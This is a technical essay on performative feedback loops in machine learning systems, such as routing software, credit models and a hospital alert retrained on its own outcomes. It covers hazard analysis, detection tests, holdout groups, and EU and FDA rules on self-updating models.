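Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has 4 near-collisions per 1,000 km on residential streets and 1 on main roads. If 5% of its driving is on residential streets, the average is 1.15. Engineers then retrain the routing software on the fleet's own journey times, and it starts to send 20% of the driving through residential streets. The average rises to 1.6, an increase of 39%, although the taxis never leave the permitted conditions. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a real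 case in Los Gatos, California, where routing software contributed to congestion on suburban roads by recommending a shortcut that could not cope with the extra cars.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe control as well as failed components. Analysts proceed as follows:

1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, which can include people and organisations.
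3. They look for control actions that could be unsafe, such as an alert that stays silent while a patient deteriorates.
4. They work out why this might happen. For example, the controller's process model, meaning its internal picture of what it controls, might be wrong.

STPA defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, so they try to prevent any release of radioactive material instead of estimating how often the wind blows towards a city. The method therefore needs no fixed rates, but it does need a boundary between the system and its environment. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing this boundary around the parts that designers have some control over. If analysts leave the patients and their records outside it, they may overlook the effect of an alert on the model's future training data.

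### The error from using old data

Methods that rely on rates and exposure estimate harm as an average over a distribution of cases. Let h(z, θ) be the harm when model θ handles case z. The expected harm is

H(θ, D) = average of h(z, θ) over cases z drawn from D

Suppose analysts have data from an earlier model, θ₀, and want to assess a new one, θ. They can calculate H(θ, D(θ₀)), but once the new model is in use, the expected harm is H(θ, D(θ)). The sensitivity ε that Perdomo and colleagues defined limits the difference. If the harm in a case changes by at most L when the data point moves by one unit, then

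|H(θ, D(θ)) − H(θ, D(θ₀))| ≤ L × ε × distance(θ, θ₀)

Replacing θ₀ with θ moves the data by at most ε times the distance between the models, and each unit of movement changes the average harm by at most L.

In the lending example, suppose each default counts as one unit of harm, so L is 1, and the feedback is 0.4. While the bank forecasts a 6% risk, 84 of every 1,000 borrowers default. If analysts use these records to assess the model that forecasts 10%, their error is at most 1 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, or 16 defaults per 1,000 borrowers. The actual error is also 16, because 100 of every 1,000 borrowers default under the new model.

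Assuming a fixed environment is tolerable if the largest error it could cause is small compared with the safety margin. A bank that can accept an error of 5 defaults per 1,000 could change its forecast by 1.25 percentage points and still rely on the old data. If feedback were as weak as the rough estimate for Wisconsin's dropout warnings, about 0.02, an analyst with the same tolerance could accept a change of 25 percentage points.

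However, small changes can add up. If the bank raised its forecast from 6% to 10% in four equal steps and compared each model only with the one before, each step would add 4 defaults per 1,000 and pass the test, but together they would add 16. Analysts can catch the total increase by comparing every new model with the one in the original safety case.

The limit covers only the harm from the change in the data. A new model can also handle the old cases worse, which ordinary testing should reveal. The limit is of little use when L is large. For a car, moving a pedestrian by half a metre can turn a near miss into a death, so even a small shift in the data could greatly increase the expected harm.

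The possible error has no useful limit when decisions depend on a threshold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* points out that the distribution map jumps when doctors treat every patient above a fixed risk, so no finite ε exists, as in the bridge example.

### A hospital alert that stops itself

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 similar patients in each period. Treatment reduces the share who deteriorate from 40% to 20%. An alert prompts doctors to treat any patient whose predicted risk is above 30%.

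Engineers fit the first model to records from before the alert existed, so it predicts a risk of 40%. Doctors treat every patient and 200 deteriorate, as the safety case expects. The engineers then retrain the model on all the patients' outcomes without recording that they received treatment. The new model predicts 20%, so the alerts stop and 400 patients deteriorate. The next retraining restores the 40% prediction and the alerts return.

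| Period | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 400 |

On average, 300 patients deteriorate per period, 50% more than in the safety case. Without the alert, 400 would deteriorate in every period, so it still prevents harm, but only half as much as the hospital expects.

Ordinary testing would approve each new model. On the records from the first period, the old model, which predicts a 40% risk of deterioration, has a squared error of 0.20, and the new model, which predicts 20%, has a squared error of 0.16. Once the new model is in use, its error rises to 0.28 and the number of patients who deteriorate doubles.

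Keeping all the old data does not help. After the first period, the pooled records contain 1,000 untreated patients and 1,000 treated ones, and 30% of the 2,000 deteriorated. The model predicts 30%, which is not above the threshold, so the alerts stop. The next predictions are 33.3%, 30%, 32% and 30%, so the alerts continue to switch on and off. The predictions approach the long-run average of 30%, so the model looks well calibrated, but an average of 300 patients still deteriorate per period.

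Doctors with different thresholds would make the response gradual. Suppose their thresholds range evenly from 10% to 50%. A prediction of 40% then leads doctors to treat three quarters of the patients, and 250 deteriorate. Retraining lowers the prediction to 25%, then raises it to 32.5%, and it eventually settles at 30%. At that point doctors treat half of the patients, and 300 deteriorate in every period. The model is now stable and accurate, but as many patients deteriorate on average as when the alerts kept switching on and off.

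In both versions, the model predicts what will happen under the hospital's current care, while doctors need to know what would happen without treatment. The example shows only that the cycle is possible. Real patients have different risks, so they would not all lose their alerts at once, and doctors might notice the change before the next retraining.

### Safeguards that fail together

Feedback can also undermine the independence that a fault tree assumes. In the earlier tree, the alert and the nurse each missed 10% of deteriorating patients. If those misses are independent, only 4 of 400 deteriorating patients should be missed by both.

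Suppose nurses come to rely on the alert and miss half of the deteriorating patients it fails to flag. Both safeguards then miss 5% of all deteriorating patients, or 20 people. If the nurses miss only 5.6% of the patients the alert flags, their overall miss rate is still 10%. Auditing each safeguard separately would reveal no problem, even though the combined failure rate is five times as high as in the safety case.

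Retraining could increase the overlap further. If nurses' notes supply the training labels, they may label patients the nurses missed as healthy, and the next model could learn to miss the same kinds of patient. If the overlap became complete, both safeguards would miss the same 40 people.

Safeguards have failed together in industrial accidents that involved no learning software. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl happened because organisations had gradually moved towards danger under pressure to cut costs, not because independent failures happened to coincide. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, notes that poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined the many layers of protection at the Bhopal chemical plant, where the operators had turned off the refrigeration.

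According to Rasmussen, such a decline is hard to see because breaching one of a system's several defences usually has no visible effect, so people do not learn that they have made the system less safe. Whether one person's shortcut is dangerous depends on which other defences colleagues have already weakened. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different parts of the company had made the decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking procedures, and no one making them could see their combined effect.

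### Misleading tests and monitors

Engineers often test a new model on recent data because older data may no longer represent the people it will serve. This is a mistake in the hospital example, because the records from before the alert show the risk without treatment, while the model that turns the alerts off scores better on the newest records. In the taxi example, recent data are better because the old records contain too little driving on residential streets. Analysts therefore need to know how the deployed model affected the data before they choose between old and new.

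Monitoring can go wrong for the same reason. In the first period, only half as many patients deteriorate as the model predicted, so the model seems to have decayed, a misreading described in the clinical studies discussed earlier. If this automatically triggers retraining, the next model is fitted to outcomes that treatment has improved and stops issuing the alerts.

All of these failures can occur in a system that has no goals and cannot plan. They require only that the hospital's model fit its latest data and that people act on its predictions.

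### Outdated process models in STPA

STPA already covers the kind of mistake the hospital made. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider process models that do not match reality, missing feedback, and control algorithms that become inadequate as conditions change. An analyst could write that the alert does not fire for a patient with a 40% risk because the model estimates 20%, and that the model underestimates the risk because the records omit treatment.

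To find this scenario, the analyst would have to draw retraining as a separate control loop. In that loop, the engineers are the controller, the alert model is the process they control, and patient records are their feedback. An analyst whose diagram shows only the alert, the doctors and the patients could miss the scenario.

Several works extend STPA to machine learning systems. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) propose DeepSTPA, which adds data collection and model training to the control loops, and demonstrate it on an automatic emergency braking system. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) uses STPA to track hazards that appear after the initial design, for instance when developers retrain a generative model or users change how they work with it. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that STPA's steps map clearly onto traditional engineered components but need reinterpretation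 for neural networks that have learned to control a system.

These extensions include retraining in the hazard analysis, but they don't by themselves estimate how strongly people will respond to a new model. The limit on expected harm requires that estimate.

### Checking assumptions after release

Leveson and Thomas also describe how to check a safety analysis while the system is in use. Their main example is TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them how to avoid them. Its safety depends on assumptions about other aircraft, for instance that they all have working transponders and will not manoeuvre suddenly in a way that makes its instructions ineffective. New kinds of aircraft, such as drones, could make these assumptions false.

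A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows what can happen when nobody checks whether the assumptions behind a hazard analysis still hold. The safety of TCAS, an onboard collision avoidance system, depended on pilots following its advice when an air traffic controller's instructions conflicted with it. Designers assumed that airlines were training pilots to do this, but one of the airlines involved had not done so for a long time. They also assumed that two controllers would be on duty, but the control centre had been breaking its two-controller rule at night for a while.

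Leveson and Thomas recommend recording how and when to check each important assumption, and what to do if it is false. They use the term "signpost" for a future event that should prompt a check. An increase in air traffic could be a signpost for TCAS. They also warn that people change their behaviour over time and use automation in ways its designers did not intend.

This procedure could cover performativity if engineers treated each new model as a signpost. In the hospital, they would record the assumption that patients without an alert have a risk below 30% even if untreated. They would find the problem by checking this assumption before the second period, but not by comparing the model with its latest records.

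### Adaptation to safety measures

Rasmussen treats people's adaptation as a normal response to a safety measure. His group often found that people compensated for such measures in ways nobody had predicted. He cites radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars as examples. If a driver with better brakes follows other cars more closely, the brakes add less safety than a test on an empty track would suggest.

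He therefore doubts that adding a safety margin is enough, since people may use it up. He recommends showing people where the limits of safe operation are and letting them practise near those limits. This resembles the control engineer's need for informative data, because people who always stay far from a limit learn little about where it is.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces this drift towards danger. The researchers built it from Rasmussen's account, so it shows that his explanation is coherent, but not how often such drift occurs. His evidence from accidents has a related limitation, because investigators study organisations that had an accident much more closely than those that drifted for years without one, or that drifted and then corrected themselves.

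### Vehicle standards

Standards for automated vehicles also address safety after the initial analysis. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, and it includes monitoring on the road. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in a safety case still hold during operation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including training data and safety after release.

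Monitoring of this kind can detect a change that the vehicle itself has caused, such as the taxis' greater exposure to residential streets, but it does not identify the cause. An engineer who saw more near-collisions might retrain the driving software to handle residential streets better, even though the routing software had caused the increase. To cover feedback fully, a safety case has to address whether the environment changed and whether the product caused the change.

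### Exo-feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, which a chatbot can illustrate. In control feedback, the chatbot chooses its next words based on what the user has written. In behaviour feedback, developers use data from conversations to update the chatbot. In exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, the chatbot changes the wider setting in which people use it, for example by changing how they search the web.

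The name can be confusing because the system does cause this change, though through processes that its designers left out of its formal specification. In Fybish and Susnjak's terms, the change is endogenous.

Gilbert and colleagues consider exo-feedback unavoidable in practice, because designers can rarely make a system's objective and planning horizon cover everything the system might affect. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* adds that this is partly a design choice, since designers decide whether people count as part of the system's state. A designer who leaves people out is likely to see changes in their behaviour as external drift.

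Their proposed remedy is a Reward Report, a document that developers update throughout the life of a system. It asks them to record, among other things:

- which changes in the environment the system takes into account and which it treats as outside drift
- how often they retrain it, why they chose that schedule, and whether they reweight or discard any data
- whether tests before release are a valid guide to its behaviour in use
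- which events should trigger a new review.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote such a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. The report includes questions about how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make Meta take it offline.

In the hospital example, the question about outside drift could lead engineers to ask why fewer patients deteriorated after the alert began. But engineers who had not thought of the effect of treatment could answer every question in good faith and still miss it. A Reward Report also has no method for calculating the resulting harm. It would work better alongside STPA, which analysts can use to look systematically for missing feedback, and the limit on expected harm, which they can use to judge how much an error could matter when the response is gradual.

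## Detecting and limiting feedback in operation

If fewer patients deteriorate after a hospital introduces an alert, the alert may be working, the patients may be healthier, or both. Engineers need to know which before they retrain the model. They usually can't tell from the records alone, but they can find out by deliberately varying what the model shows.

### Why drift monitors can't identify the cause

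A drift monitor compares recent data or errors with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ too much. A mild winter or successful alerts from the model could halve the number of patients who deteriorate, and the monitor would raise the same alarm in either case.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested two common monitors on simulated data in which predictions affected which cases arrived next. ADWIN, applied to the data, detected all but the weakest feedback but could not distinguish it from drift with outside causes. DDM, which monitors the model's error rate, detected no feedback because the feedback did not increase the model's errors.

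A loop that has settled is harder still to notice, because the data stop changing.

### Varying predictions at random

Suppose the lender sets interest rates for a random half of its borrowers as if their default risk were 6%, and for the other half as if it were 10%. If 8.4% of the first group and 10% of the second then default, the estimated feedback is the 1.6-point difference in default rates divided by the 4-point difference in forecasts, or 0.4. A recession that raised both default rates equally would not change this estimate, but it could distort an estimate made by comparing two successive retrainings.

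Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test of this kind for use before a model exists. Engineers assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, let people act on it, and compare the outcomes with a chi-squared test. If p₀ and p₁ are the outcome rates in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

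The number 3.84 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The formula sets the expected result exactly at this threshold, so a test of that size would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many cases:

| Example | Outcome rates | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital alert | 20% and 40% | 41 | 82 |
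| Lender, feedback 0.4 | 8.4% and 10% | 2,500 | 5,100 |
| Lender, feedback 0.04 | 6.24% and 6.4% | 178,000 | 363,000 |

Weak feedback is very expensive to detect, but it is also less likely to make retraining diverge. A lender could therefore reasonably stop looking for feedback once it has ruled out any strong enough to matter.

Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. Position may have had a similarly small effect in the women's section that the test missed.

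The simple version of the test compares only overall outcome rates. If a warning helps one group and harms another equally, the two effects cancel out and the test detects no effect. Slow outcomes, such as graduation, also make the test harder to use.

### Testing a live stream of cases

The 2024 method looks for a different effect, in which predictions change the kinds of cases that arrive. For example, fraudsters might submit more applications of a type that the model lets through. The method works as follows:

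1. Engineers divide the range of one feature into bands and give neighbouring bands opposite predictions, regardless of what the model would predict.
2. After a fixed number of cases, such as 1,000, they swap the predictions.
3. They compare the first and last 100 cases of each period to see whether correctly predicted cases became more or less common.
4. After many periods, they test whether these changes followed the predictions.

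An outside change would produce the same pattern only if it reversed on the same schedule as the predictions. In simulations, sudden outside changes caused few false alarms, but detection worsened when these changes came more often than the swaps.

Each simulation used 100,000 cases. When the feedback was self-negating, the method detected it in every run at one moderately strong setting, in half of the runs at a tenth of that strength, and in only 4% at a hundredth. It also raised a false alarm in 10% of the runs without feedback. Across all the experiments, false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider these rates low, but they set the significance threshold at 1%.

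The method failed on credit-card data with only 0.17% fraudulent cases. It also worked less well when a model that caused its own feedback handled a quarter or more of the cases, so it is best used before the loop settles. The researchers added the feedback to all their data sets artificially, so the method's performance on real feedback is unknown. Using it would also mean deliberately making wrong decisions about real people.

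### Confidence intervals under feedback

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for error in the latest sample. With feedback, an error in one round also changes the data for the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives intervals that also account for errors carried over from earlier rounds.

For the lender, 40% of an error carries over to the next round, where it adds 0.4², or 16%, of the error's original variance. Over many rounds the total variance approaches 1/(1 − 0.16), or 1.19 times that of a single sample, which makes the interval 9% wider. If 90% carried over, the interval would be 2.3 times as wide.

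An interval for the stable model also has to allow for how far the current model still is from it. Li and colleagues add a margin of 2Bρᵗ after t rounds, where B is a known limit on the size of the parameters. If the lender knows that neither its first forecast nor the stable one exceeds 20%, the margin after four rounds is 2 × 20 × 0.4⁴, or about 1 percentage point. With a ρ of 0.9, the margin would be about 26 points, too wide to be useful.

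The method requires ρ to be below 1. To estimate how errors carry over, engineers must also collect data under slightly altered versions of the model, one for each parameter, for instance by varying prices slightly across local markets. That is manageable for a policy with two or three parameters but not for a large neural network. In simulations with two parameters, the intervals approached their intended 90% coverage as the sample size grew, but the feedback in those simulations was very weak.

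### Holding out a random group

To limit feedback through outcomes, a hospital can withhold the model's predictions from a random group of patients and train the next model only on that group's data. Doctors treat this holdout group as they would without the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. A model retrained on all patients would underestimate the danger for women like those aspirin had protected.

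The hospital cannot simply train on patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors may have left them untreated because their scores were low, so they don't represent the patients who need the warning.

The alert that stops itself shows how large a holdout should be. In that example, 40% of untreated patients and 20% of treated ones deteriorate, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. If the hospital trains each model on the latest holdout group, a small group may by chance have a rate of 30% or less, which turns off the alerts for the next period:

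| Patients held out of 1,000 | Chance that the alerts stop | Average number who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 253 |
| 50 | 10% | 228 |
| 100 | 2% | 224 |
| 200 | Under 1% | 240 |

Without a holdout, the average was 300. Using a holdout group of 100 gave a much better result, even though 20 of its members deteriorated because they weren't treated.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen holdout, the total cost for a population of N grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3). A population 1,000 times larger would have at most about 100 times the cost, because the share of people held out can shrink. A lasting model error affects everybody, so its cost grows in proportion to N. The argument depends on the true risk drifting over time, since otherwise the hospital could keep its first model.

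A holdout fails if the model influences it indirectly. Doctors who see alerts for some patients may learn to recognise the same signs in others. If they then treat the holdout patients too, the next model will again underestimate the untreated risk.

### The objection to withholding a warning

Fybish and Susnjak note that a hospital has to resolve ethical questions before it uses a holdout. The patients in the holdout receive worse care so that the model will work better for others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to use one, because the alternatives spread the model's errors over the whole population.

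The table supports them on total harm, but even if the total is lower, a patient who deteriorated because the hospital withheld a warning still has grounds for complaint. Researchers usually justify withholding a treatment in a clinical trial by uncertainty about whether it works, and a hospital loses that justification once it knows that its alert is effective. The problem is worst where a holdout is most useful, because a more effective alert distorts the records more and withholding it does more harm.

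The objection is weaker for a system like Wisconsin's dropout warnings, whose benefit was uncertain. When the benefit is clear and the harm serious, the hospital should at least ask for consent, keep the group as small as possible, and consider whether it could use good treatment records instead.

### Logging, weighting and exploration

Logging means recording what the model predicted, what people saw and what they did in response. It helps with every channel by making correction possible, but the correction itself is a separate step. Logging also takes staff time and creates sensitive records. A log of treatments would have let the hospital's engineers see that their data contained no untreated patients, but they could not have learned from it what would happen to patients without treatment. The equivalent for policing is a record of where officers patrolled and for how long.

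Engineers can use such a log to correct for selective observation with Horvitz-Thompson weighting, as in the policing example, but the estimates become noisier. If a bank approves a random 1% of a group of applicants, each borrower counts as 100 people, so one unexpected default counts as 100. Weighting fails if the chance of being observed is unknown or zero.

Deliberate exploration lets a bank observe groups it would otherwise always reject. Control engineers use probing signals in a similar way. Suppose a bank would normally reject 10,000 applicants a year and approves a random 1% of them. If 30 of these 100 borrowers default, the bank can estimate the group's default rate as 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. The bank loses money on the 30 bad loans, and the borrowers who default are harmed too. Exploration also does not remove other kinds of feedback. If the bank charges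 these borrowers high rates because it expects them to default, it learns their default rate only at those rates. Exploration provides too little information if it is too rare, and it is unsuitable where a wrong decision would do unacceptable harm.

### Modelling the outcome without intervention

Engineers can include treatment in the model instead of withholding it, and predict what would happen to each patient without it. This addresses feedback through outcomes, but it requires good records and careful causal analysis. It fails if the data contain no comparable untreated patients, or if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons they did not record.

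Engineers can also correct for people's response in advance if they know its form. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, assume that each prediction changes the probability of an outcome by a known linear rule. This lets them estimate a model's error after deployment using only pre-deployment data. They also show that learning from that data alone is impossible if the response could take any form.

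Even a correct adjustment can have bad results if it only minimises prediction error. Suppose a road has a 60% chance of a traffic jam. If a navigation app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and the chance falls to 30%, so the prediction is wrong 70% of the time. If the app predicts a clear road, more drivers come and the chance rises to 68%, so the prediction is wrong 68% of the time. The corrected method of Kirev and colleagues would predict a clear road because that has the lower error, even though a jam is then more than twice as likely as if it had predicted one. Engineers who want less traffic have to include traffic in the objective.

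### Slowing or stopping retraining

Regularisation, the penalty that makes the simple video loop converge, can limit runaway feedback through outcomes or features. It reduces accuracy, and it does not recover missing records or guarantee that the loop converges to a good result. Fybish and Susnjak also describe research in which retrained models relied increasingly on the majority and left minority groups under-represented. One remedy combines retraining with an objective that protects those groups.

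Releasing models less often gives people time to finish responding and engineers time to measure the response, but the model becomes outdated if the world changes in the meantime. Less frequent releases also do not weaken the feedback, and they can prolong the harm. If the hospital's alert switches off at one retraining and back on at the next, yearly releases would leave patients without warnings for a year instead of a month. Smaller changes at each release would help more in that case.

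Freezing the model stops the retraining loop in every channel. The hospital, for example, would keep using its first model to issue alerts. But people continue to respond to a frozen model, and its errors remain. A police force that froze a biased patrol map would keep the bias from growing but would also stop correcting it. Freezing works best when the first model is good and conditions the model doesn't influence change slowly.

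### Changing the world and learning from it

*Performative Learning Theory* gives a more general reason to keep early data. It proves upper limits on how badly a model can perform on people outside its training sample. These limits loosen as more people in the sample respond to the predictions, so a job centre that changes more people's outcomes has a weaker guarantee about how its model will work elsewhere.

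The researchers illustrated this with data on 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. Treating these changes as responses to predictions gave a limit of 0.30 on the difference between the model's loss on the general population and on its training data. Sampling error contributed 0.01 of this and the response 0.29. The limit is loose, since always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

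Another illustration simulated sending between 1% and 50% of job seekers to training that always worked, and the limit rose with the share. Both calculations concern the worst case, not the error a job centre would observe. The data also lacked the historical predictions, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 1,816 people changed in response to a model.

Under the theory, the job centre should use the first model, which has the tightest guarantee, and use later samples to estimate how strongly people respond. This works when the population changes only because of the model. If the population also drifts for other reasons, the first model gradually becomes less reliable, and the job centre needs fresh data from people whom the predictions have not affected.

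### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

Article 15(4) is not yet in force for these systems, so no regulator can have enforced it against them. The Digital Omnibus, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

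A bank with a self-updating credit model would have to trace how its decisions affect later training data and choose a remedy, such as exploration or weighting. The article does not specify a numerical limit or a test, and its wording leaves gaps. A bank that refits its model by hand might argue that the released system does not continue to learn. A developer might deny that a self-fulfilling forecast is biased, since such a forecast can match the records perfectly.

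The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats monitoring after release as key to managing systems that keep learning. But that monitoring excludes sensitive operational data held by police, which could include the patrol records a supplier needs to detect selective observation.

### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future updates to medical devices in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes to learning systems from a new assessment if the developer specified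 them at the start.

For the hospital alert, a plan would state which data the company will use for retraining, how well a new version must perform, and what happens if it falls short. The alert could still stop itself under such a plan. If the company tested each version on the latest treated patients, the model that turns the alerts off would pass. To prevent this, the plan would have to require treatment records and a test on patients whose care the alert had not influenced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues made a similar criticism of the FDA's 2019 proposal, warning that bias caused by updating could go undetected.

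The FDA has authorised devices with predetermined change control plans, but authorisation shows only that the agency accepted the procedure for updating them. Public summaries usually describe the permitted changes, not how later versions performed. To show that a plan had controlled feedback, a study would need results from several successive updates, compared with outcomes in patients treated without the model.
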